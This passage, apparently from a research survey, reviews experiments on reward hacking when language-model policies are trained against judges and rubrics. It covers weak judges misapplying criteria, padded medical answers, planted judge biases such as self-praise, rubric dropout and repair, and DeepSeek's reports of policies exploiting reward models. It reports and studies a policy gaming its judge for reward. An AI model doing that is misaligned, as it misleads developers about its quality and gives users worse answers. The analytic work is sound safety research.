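The comparison with the Bradley-Terry model lacks an important control, a run that trains the policy on ranks computed from the Bradley-Terry scores. A developer could compute these ranks by counting how many other responses or anchors each response beats. Without that run, the generative judge's advantage could come from its better choices, from the use of ranks, or from both. The generative judge also had the raters' explanations to learn from, much as Ye and Benton's text judge had the expert's critiques.

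These experiments also reveal little about reward hacking. Like Malik and colleagues' paper, *RRC* reports only the best version of each policy, in this case chosen on a validation set, so the results can't show any exploitation that came later. *RRC* is good evidence that a generative judge's usefulness depends on how developers turn its verdicts into rewards, but not that such a judge withstands more optimisation.

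### What each study varied

None of these studies trained a policy against an SPCT judge. *RRC* comes closest to the comparison that would test SPCT's robustness, because it trained a generative judge and a Bradley-Terry model on the same preferences and used an outside model as the evaluator. An equivalent test for SPCT would also have to continue each run until quality falls, repeat it with several random seeds, and include a judge that writes critiques using criteria from another source.

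| Study | Text before the verdict | Criteria | Criteria the judge writes itself | How the judges learned | Reference evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | None | None | No | Comparisons, scalar models only | The larger reward model that supplied the labels | Quality rises, peaks and falls; larger reward models hold out longer |
| *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* | None | Fixed qualities, for one of the judges | No | Bradley-Terry loss, with or without ratings of each quality | A 7-billion-parameter reward model | Adding the ratings prevented the fall in quality |
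| Ye and Benton, trained judges | Varied | Not varied separately | Not required | Imitation of full gradings, or Huber loss on scores | The expert model that supplied the gradings | The text judge recovered the full gap; the scalar judge failed within 200 steps per round |
| Ye and Benton, rubrics | Yes | Varied: none, one general rubric, or one per task | No, the expert model wrote them | No training | The same expert model | Up to 35% of the gap with a general rubric; little or nothing with one per task |
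| Raychev and colleagues | Varied | None required | Not required | Imitation of labels, or GRPO on verdicts | An answer-only model that supplied the labels | Answer-only judges did better in seven of eight settings; a second evaluator was inconclusive |
| *RRC* | Varied | None required | Not required | Bradley-Terry loss, or training on verdicts and raters' explanations | GPT-5 on two chat benchmarks, plus tests with checkable answers | Little difference with probabilities as rewards; generative judges did better with wins |

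## Experiments that train a policy against written rubrics

A rubric breaks a judge's task into yes-or-no questions about a response. The reward is then the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a parent asks how to look after a toddler with a fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to saying when to call a doctor, 3 to explaining how much the child should drink, and −2 to recommending aspirin, which is unsafe for young children. A response that says when to call a doctor but mentions neither drinks nor aspirin earns 5 points for the advice and 2 for not recommending aspirin, so its reward is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge mistakes "keep your child comfortable" for advice about drinking, the reward rises to 1.0, and training makes such vague phrases more likely.

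In most of the experiments below, people or language models wrote the rubrics before training began, so each prompt kept the same criteria throughout training. DeepSeek-GRM-27B, by contrast, writes new criteria after reading the responses and gives each response one overall score. A finding about fixed rubrics therefore applies to self-written criteria only if its cause is also present when the judge writes the criteria.

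### Exploiting a weak judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of reward hacking: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves something out. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection.

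Each domain had two training runs that differed only in the judge. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B the strong one. The reference evaluator was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of criteria in each domain.

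Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the judge had not credited at the previous check but credited now. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 30%. Counting only new credit excludes what the policy could already do before training. The measure is also cautious, because credit counts as valid if even one panel member accepts the criterion.

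| Domain | Exploitation rate, weak judge | Exploitation rate, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel found no value in about two thirds of what the policy had just learned to get credit for. The proxy reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. With the strong judge, both scores rose together.

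In the test before training, the judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. The starting rate of 39% is higher because it is a share of the criteria the judge credited, and the untrained policy met only a minority of all criteria. For example, if a response meets 30 of 100 criteria, and the judge misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 others, then 10 of its 33 credits are wrong.

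The two judges differed much less on responses that medical and science experts had labelled than they did in training. On the labelled responses, the weak judge's F1 score was about 4 to 6 points below the strong judge's, while in training it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria. The panel members agreed with the experts no better than the strong judge did, so the strong judge's rates of 15% to 28% may partly reflect the panel's mistakes.

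Training a more capable policy did not prevent exploitation. When trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
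|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

Under the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (19% by the paper's figures, though its text gives a quarter). Under the strong judge, the score stayed close to its peak. The researchers ran each setting once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

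They also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and then compare how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in its prompt:

gap = average per token of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with it).

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy's responses without the rubric become more like those it would write if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's own score didn't show when this peak occurred, because it rose until the end of the run or nearly so. A developer using a judge like DeepSeek-GRM-27B has no fixed rubric to show the policy and would have to build one, for example by merging the criteria from many judgements.

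### Three ways to misapply a criterion

To find out how the policies earned undeserved credit, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 cases in one sentence and a smaller model sort the explanations. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. For example, a criterion might ask for the side effects of a drug and what to do about them, and the response gives only the side effects.
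- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. A response that recommends a blood test might get credit for explaining why the test is necessary.
- In 29.4%, the judge checked too loosely. It accepted a related idea in place of the required one, or was satisfied that the response was on the right topic.

These proportions hardly changed during training and were similar for medicine and science, and for both judges. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake less often. Unclear instructions can't fully explain the first group, because the grading prompt required the judges to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples.

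None of these mistakes depends on who wrote the criterion. A judge that writes "explains the side effects and how to manage them" for itself can still give credit to a response that meets only half of it. The SPCT paper attributes most of the wrong verdicts it examined from DeepSeek-GRM-27B to the critiques, which suggests that such a judge does misapply its own criteria. Writing criteria with one requirement each might prevent some of these errors, but SPCT does not train the judge to do so.

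The choice of judge also matters when the rubric stays the same. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics with five different judges, and the results varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best individual judge. Giving more weight to confident verdicts and leaving out responses on which the judges disagreed strongly beat every individual judge on HealthBench and on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Combining judges selectively can therefore reduce errors in applying the rubric.

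### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the original medical policy with responses from the policy at the end of training with the strong judge. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's response for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original policy's response for 78.4% when they judged without it.

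The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

During training, the policy learned to include more, and its responses became almost three times as long. In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalise errors or other unwanted content. The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers were among the easiest gains, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%.

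Someone writing a rubric on fever can list the facts that a good answer contains, but can't list every false or irrelevant statement that a policy might add. Each extra sentence may therefore meet another criterion and is very unlikely to lose credit.

The researchers point out that their evidence is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the "presence" criteria also tended to be longer and to make more claims, including more false ones, but nobody tested whether changing the balance of the rubric would change the policy's behaviour. HealthBench offers a partial comparison, since its rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to penalising unwanted content. On those prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, although the policy had trained on the other rubrics.

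The prompt for the judges without the rubric also contained criteria. It listed the qualities in the table, emphasized factual correctness, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Those instructions may explain some of these judges' preference for the original policy. The result is still a warning about rubrics, because users probably want medical answers to be accurate and relevant, and the trained policy got worse at both.

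Self-written criteria could cover items missing from a rubric. A judge given a bloated response can add "avoids irrelevant detail" to its list, and one given an invented statistic can add "makes no unsupported claims". It is less clear whether it will. In the neuroscience example from the SPCT paper, DeepSeek-GRM-27B wrote criteria for analogies, comprehensiveness, clarity and engagement, but none for accuracy. The four general criteria in its prompt include level of detail but not brevity. Its critiques could therefore also lean towards content that is easy to add.

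### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't tell which of its many biases a policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known bias. In their environment, CHERRL, a judge first scores the response by the rubric. A second judge checks for one irrelevant feature and adds a bonus if it finds it:

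proxy reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The policy receives only the total, but the researchers can track both parts. They planted four biases, one per run: for particular words, for phrases that wish the user well, for praising one's own answer, and for a particular layout. Developers had already reported self-praise as a trick in their own training runs. The researchers used each bias on two tasks, instruction following (with the VerInstruct dataset) and health conversations (with HealthBench). The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model served as both judges.

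The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were friendly phrases in instruction following and layout in health conversations, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features in response to such prompts, so training had little to reinforce.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the proxy reward exceeded the rubric score by a set amount, on average, and a set share of the top-scoring responses showed the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

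They also measured how strongly each feature was associated with success over the first 60 steps. The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
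| Health | Friendly phrases | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner when the feature had been correlated with good work, possibly because training makes the feature more common as it makes good work more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. There were only six runs, but the order of discovery stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0.

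Once the policy had found a bias, its use of the corresponding feature usually spread quickly. The exception was layout, which was hard for the policy to produce. When asked directly for the required layout, the policy succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

The last column of the table gives scores on HealthBench for the health runs and on IFBench, a separate test, for the instruction runs. Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. In the instruction task, all three hacked policies ended below their starting score. In the health task, two improved by a small fraction of the normal gain, and the self-praising one fell below its starting score. Self-praise was the last bias the policies found, but it led to the lowest scores in both tasks.

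Hacking was harder to see on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares responses. The policy that had learned to praise itself in the instruction task scored 10.5, against 10.3 for the original policy and 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the comparing model is biased toward some of the same tricks. If so, the reference evaluator shares some of the judge's errors, a danger discussed earlier.

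CHERRL's bonus doesn't depend on the rubric, so new criteria wouldn't remove it. As argued earlier, varied criteria help only against a preference that some lists express and others don't. Broad criteria such as "thorough" or "well organised" are also vulnerable. Good answers often have these qualities, so the policy is likely to learn early how to fake them.

### Finding the onset in training logs

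Because the researchers had planted the biases, they knew roughly when each hack began and could also test automatic detectors. Their own detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from a finished run, but doesn't see the rubric score and the bonus separately. It compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what the policy is exploiting, tests it with small programs and narrows down when the exploitation began.

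The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its onset estimates differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Most of the error came from the layout run, where hacking developed so gradually that the reference onset ranges from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents also found all the hacks but dated them less accurately. One that used the same underlying model was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor, which examined samples from single steps, including the policy's reasoning, missed three of the six hacks. Giving it the scores didn't help. A response that ends by praising itself may look harmless until it is seen alongside hundreds of others that do the same.

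Every run in this comparison contained a hack, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas real judges have several at once. If a judge writes its own criteria, an agent of this kind could also read those criteria and the judge's critiques. A steady rise in mentions of "comprehensive coverage" could be a clue to hacking, though it might also reflect real changes in the responses.

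### Testing whether varied criteria are harder to exploit

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of varying rubrics during training. At each training step, they removed a random part of every rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and calculated the reward from the rest. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The removed criteria could return the next time the prompt came up.

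One experiment trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference evaluator, graded responses to different prompts, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses kept rising to 72%.

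The table gives the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, after hacking had set in.

| Policy | Domain | No dropout | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
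| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout helped or made no difference in every row. But it hardly changed a policy's best score, and quality still fell after that peak, though more slowly. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. A developer who could detect the peak and stop there would gain little from dropout.

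The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half of the criteria removed twice. One run averaged 26.2, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1, slightly below the run that kept all the criteria. The evidence from science is better because scores improved at all three model sizes, by up to 7 points.

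Their explanation for the gains fits the earlier distinction between bias and noise. Suppose that each criterion stays in the rubric with probability 1 − f. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let δ be the difference between the response's verdict on it (0 or 1) and the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the response's advantage then has

mean = (1 − f) × sum of wδ, and variance = f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ².

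With dropout, the mean advantage is the ordinary advantage scaled down, so on average the policy should still prefer the same responses, but the reliability of the signal changes. For example, two responses might both be 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion with a weight of 4 and the other because of four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If f is one half, the lead averages 2 points for both, but its standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement, and the policy should learn it more slowly. The researchers call this an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

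If self-written criteria are hard to exploit because they are unpredictable, voting would weaken that protection. Averaging over eight independent lists of criteria would divide the variance by eight and leave the mean unchanged, so the policy would again face something close to a fixed rubric. Voting may still make the judge more accurate.

Random removal also has to cover all the criteria that reward the same trick. RubricHub's rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria reward a step-by-step layout and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. In a second version, the researchers grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a whole. This raised average reference scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over removing criteria separately. The 2.8-point gain compares single runs of the medical policy that they trained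 twice with each method, and averaging both runs reduces it to about 0.9 points. Still, group removal scored higher for every size and domain, which fits the earlier point that rewording a criterion offers no protection.

For the largest medical policy, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the score by 0.4 to 2.0 points, but removing 60% lowered it by 0.5 points, possibly because too few criteria remained to cover what a good response needs. A judge that writes only four or five criteria could have the same problem.

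These experiments therefore support a modest version of the claim that varied criteria are harder to exploit. They removed criteria at random from a sound list, regardless of what the policy wrote. A judge that writes its own list may repeatedly use the same criteria, repeatedly omit the same ones, or choose criteria that suit the response it is grading, none of which would give the same protection. The judge also still made errors. Even in the best science run, GPT-4o-mini credited about 30% of the criteria against the reference evaluator's verdict.

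### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for loopholes in each rubric and repairs them over several rounds, before the policy can exploit them. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and a separate judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the faulty response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer approves the change.

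In one example, the question is about the capital of France. The first rubric requires only that the response name Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia still gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

The researchers first tested the rubrics on fixed pairs of responses. Across nine test sets, the average accuracy at picking the better response was 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question and 77.1% with repaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66.

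Two reduced versions of the method help explain the gain. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults, without writing a response. It was 72.8% when the model wrote responses without planting a fault and no judge checked them. This bears on self-written criteria because a judge like DeepSeek-GRM-27B is also given responses when it writes its criteria. The comparison suggests that seeing responses helps a little and that knowing one contains a particular fault helps much more, but during ordinary training the judge isn't told which response is faulty.

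The researchers then trained three small policies against their own rubrics and those of four other methods. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, their advantage over rubrics written directly from the question was 6.2 points for the weakest policy and 0.7 points for the strongest.

The evidence on reward hacking is weaker. The gains held after corrections for length and formatting, which the researchers describe as indirect evidence that their method reduces hacking. They don't report how quality changed during training, so it isn't clear whether policies would take longer to exploit the repaired rubrics. The method also relies on language models to detect faults, so a fault that they all miss stays in the rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that generated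 rubrics can fail when a request pushes for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. An honest response has to say so, but a rubric may reward a confident answer instead. They tested the rubrics with adversarial answers and did not train a policy.

### Updating rubrics and training their writers

A rubric can also become less useful during training. Once every response to a prompt meets all the criteria, the rubric gives GRPO no training signal for that prompt. The policy may also have developed a fault that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. Several methods therefore change the rubrics as training proceeds.

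*DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubrics to train a policy that writes long research reports. The rubrics draw on search results and are updated as the policy finds new evidence or changes its behaviour. *DR Tulu* argues that a model writing a rubric from memory may lack the knowledge to judge such reports, and that using one general rubric for every question encourages reward hacking. But making rubrics specific to each question is not enough to prevent reward hacking, as Ye and Benton's rubrics for individual story topics showed.

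*MetaRubric* (2026) revises a rubric's criteria and their weights in response to the policy's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. Without that restriction, the rubric could follow the policy too closely and drift from the user's request.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, update the rubric writer only when the rewards stop being informative. Their method distinguishes groups of responses that score equally because they are alike from groups that score equally because the rubric fails to tell them apart. It stores the second kind and, once the rewards have stayed saturated for a while, pauses the policy's training to train the rubric writer on them. They report better results on all eight tasks than the best method with a fixed schedule. However, a rubric that separates responses more sharply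 isn't necessarily harder to exploit, since it could separate them by length.

*EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the policy and the rubric writer together. The writer can include criteria with negative weights, for example to penalise known hacking patterns. It receives only the query, so a response can't directly influence the criteria used to score it. The policy's responses can still influence later criteria, because the writer's training depends on them.

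Other methods train both the rubric writer and its judge before using them to train the policy. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* does this for judges that compare two responses. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) does it for judges that score each response separately, which suits GRPO better. It alternates between training the writer and training the judge, keeping the other fixed each time. It rewards the writer for short, non-repetitive rubrics that lead the judge to score the preferred response higher. As with SPCT, the training signal is a preference label, so the writer can learn the raters' biases.

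Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter rubric writers from both methods on fixed responses. Those writers scored 68.5% and 63.9%, below the 70.1% for rubrics from an untrained model. These results are little evidence of whether joint training helps, because the untrained model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a different model from the trained writers, and the figures come from a competing team.

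Updating a rubric writer's weights during the run changes the target the policy is trained against. A judge with fixed weights can respond to new behaviour only to the extent that it can already recognise it.

### What changes when the judge writes the criteria

Among these experiments, *Compute as Teacher* (2025) comes closest to comparing self-written criteria with good criteria from another source. A model combines its own attempts at a question into a reference answer, then derives a rubric from that answer for its own training. On health questions, policies trained this way did about as well as those trained with physicians' rubrics for two of the three models tested. For all three models, they did better than policies trained with a judge that only checked whether a response matched the reference answer. So a model can, at least sometimes, write criteria good enough to learn from. However,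 the experiment compares final results, not resistance to reward hacking, and the model writes its rubric from a reference answer instead of while scoring.

Self-written criteria are most likely to reduce failures caused by stale or missing rubric items. A fixed fever rubric can't penalise an invented statistic that its writer didn't foresee, but a judge reading the response can. This helps only if the judge recognises the fault, and RubricBench found that judges' own lists often omit requirements that an expert would include. If a judge omits the same items every time, the policy is trained against an incomplete rubric, much like the ones that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

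A judge that wrote its own criteria would still make errors in applying them. A general bias like the ones in CHERRL would also remain, because it doesn't depend on the list of criteria. In the medical runs, replacing a weak judge with a strong one cut the final exploitation rate from 65% to about 20%, with the rubrics unchanged. No experiment shows a comparable effect from letting the judge write the criteria, so a developer with a limited budget might gain more from a stronger judge than from self-written criteria.

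When a judge writes its own criteria, a response may also influence them in its own favour, which a fixed rubric prevents. If a digression leads the judge to add a criterion that the digression satisfies, the judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward the response for digressing.

The methods in this section mostly prevent this by fixing the list or writing it from the query alone, so they can't show how often it happens. The exploitation rate wouldn't detect it either, because a panel using the judge's list would agree that the response meets the extra item. To measure it, the comparison suggested earlier between criteria written before and after reading the responses would have to include training one policy on each kind of list. The reference evaluator would then have to score both policies by a list that neither had influenced.

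## What developers report from their own training runs

Developers' technical reports describe training at a larger scale than any of these experiments. The policies in the rubric experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has 671 billion. A report can establish that a developer used a method in a large run, or that a failure occurred. But developers rarely publish a second run with the other kind of judge for comparison, and a single reported failure doesn't show how often such failures occur.

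The reports also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Wang and colleagues, who built the CHERRL environment, observe that reward hacking under rubrics is often visible only after training has gone badly wrong, so milder cases probably go unreported. Developers may choose a judge because it needs fewer labels or fits their existing software, so adoption doesn't show that the judge is hard to exploit.

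### A 400-step limit on preference rewards

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they used rule-based checks instead of neural reward models for maths, code and logic. They had seen policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power. An earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

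The researchers trained two scalar reward models to score responses to open-ended requests. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as DeepSeek-R1, plus a scalar head. It learned from 66,000 pairs of responses with a pairwise loss, the family that includes the Bradley-Terry loss. The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. It scored the policy's reasoning as well as its final answer. Its training examples stopped at 8,192 tokens, but the policy could write up to 32,768 in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so the safety model may have had to score much longer texts than it was trained on.

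DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, acted as a generative judge and produced the labels for the helpfulness model. It compared each pair four times, with the two responses in random order to address position bias, and the researchers averaged its scores. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. To address length bias, they made sure that the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall.

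The policy still exploited the reward model. In one run, its helpfulness reward kept rising while its results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. Guo and colleagues attribute such failures to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, but they don't identify what the policy exploited.

Programming problems are useful as a reference evaluator because code tests don't depend on the prose style that the helpfulness model rewards. However, they measure a skill that the model wasn't trained to judge, and training on chat could reduce coding ability even if the model judged helpfulness perfectly. The falling score is therefore good evidence that the training was doing damage, but weaker evidence that the responses became less helpful.

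The researchers responded by limiting how long the policy trained against the judge. They added preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. The KL penalty probably did little to limit how far the policy moved. In the first stage, its weight was only 0.001, and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. They kept most of these settings for the final stage.

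The table compares the model before and after that final stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Programming improved this time, so 400 steps of preference rewards were apparently few enough to avoid the earlier damage. Rule-based rewards were also active throughout the stage and may explain much of the improvement. The large gains in chat are harder to interpret because a version of GPT-4 graded both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The policy may have learned partly to write better answers and partly to write what such graders prefer.

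Guo and colleagues regard reward hacking as unsolved. They argue that any reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, they had human annotators create examples for the policy to imitate, and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. Their warning covers both generative and scalar judges, but they did not try a generative judge in the same run, so their experience doesn't show whether one would have resisted exploitation for longer.

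### From scalar to generative judges

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers to open-ended questions, voting over several judgements to produce feedback for training. Six votes raised its accuracy on Reward Bench from 87.0% to 89.6%. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on reasoning, 2.8 on difficult chat and 2.5 on safety, and stayed at 96.9% on ordinary chat. The developers write that this feedback made alignment more effective and robust, but these figures measure only accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

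Guo and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V3 to help select the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples that DeepSeek-R1 learned to imitate. For some of them, DeepSeek-V3 received the correct answer, analysed the model's solution and marked it correct or incorrect. Zhao and colleagues found that judges often accept empty responses on a similar task. A judge that only filters examples can still let bad ones through, but the risk is lower because the policy isn't repeatedly updated to raise that judge's score.

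By December 2025, DeepSeek was using a generative reward model in the main reinforcement learning stage. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), reasoning and agent tasks still received rule-based rewards, along with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. For general tasks, the generative reward model scored responses against each prompt's own rubrics. The developers also wrote detailed rubrics for some web-search tasks, where they wanted the policy to be both helpful and factually reliable.

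DeepSeek-GRM-27B writes its own criteria, but the description of DeepSeek-V3.2 doesn't mention a judge that does this. The description is therefore evidence that DeepSeek used written criteria at scale, but not that it used SPCT, which it had introduced eight months earlier.

DeepSeek-V3.2 trained for thousands of steps in a single stage that combined reasoning, agent and general tasks, while DeepSeek-R1 trained with preference rewards for 400 steps. We can't conclude from the longer run that the newer judge was much harder to exploit, because the judge scored only the responses to general tasks. If a tenth of the prompts were general tasks, the judge would score about as many responses in 2,000 steps as in 200 steps on general tasks alone.

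The developers also changed other parts of the training. They corrected their estimate of the KL penalty, because the usual estimate can produce very large and noisy updates when the policy has become much less likely than the reference model to write a particular word. They also found that different domains needed different penalty strengths, and that maths sometimes did best with no penalty. A longer run could therefore be due to these changes as well as to a better judge. The developers did not publish a curve comparing the judge's score with an outside evaluator's on general tasks, so over-optimization remains possible.

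### A policy that acts as its own judge

With DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rubric-guided training data and having the policy act as its own generative judge. Reinforcement learning jointly improves how well the policy writes responses and how well it judges them. The developers claim that the model's reasoning carries over into its judgements and results in "highly robust scoring", but they give no figures for this.

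They also say that the approach needs few human annotations, whereas scalar models traditionally need many. But a scalar model can also be trained with little human labelling, as DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model was, using pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3. The advantage therefore doesn't necessarily come from the form of the judge's output. A scalar model trained this way may still need many machine labels, and it inherits the preferences of the model that produced them.

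Using the policy as the judge may help because a strong model should misapply fewer criteria than a small one, and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation when the rubrics stayed the same. The judge can also improve as the policy improves, instead of falling behind it.

The corresponding risk is that the model makes the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as a writer. If it has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to take together, it may recommend the combination and then score that advice as fully accurate. An independent judge might catch the error. Training the judge helps only if the training data cover that error or teach a way of checking that would catch it.

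When the policy and the judge share one set of weights, an update to the policy can also change the judge. An update that makes the model write more reassuring answers might also make it rate reassurance more highly. In Ye and Benton's experiment, each update to the judge added new grades from an outside expert. Without new outside information, a changing judge could drift in the same direction as the policy, and the drift would not show in its scores.

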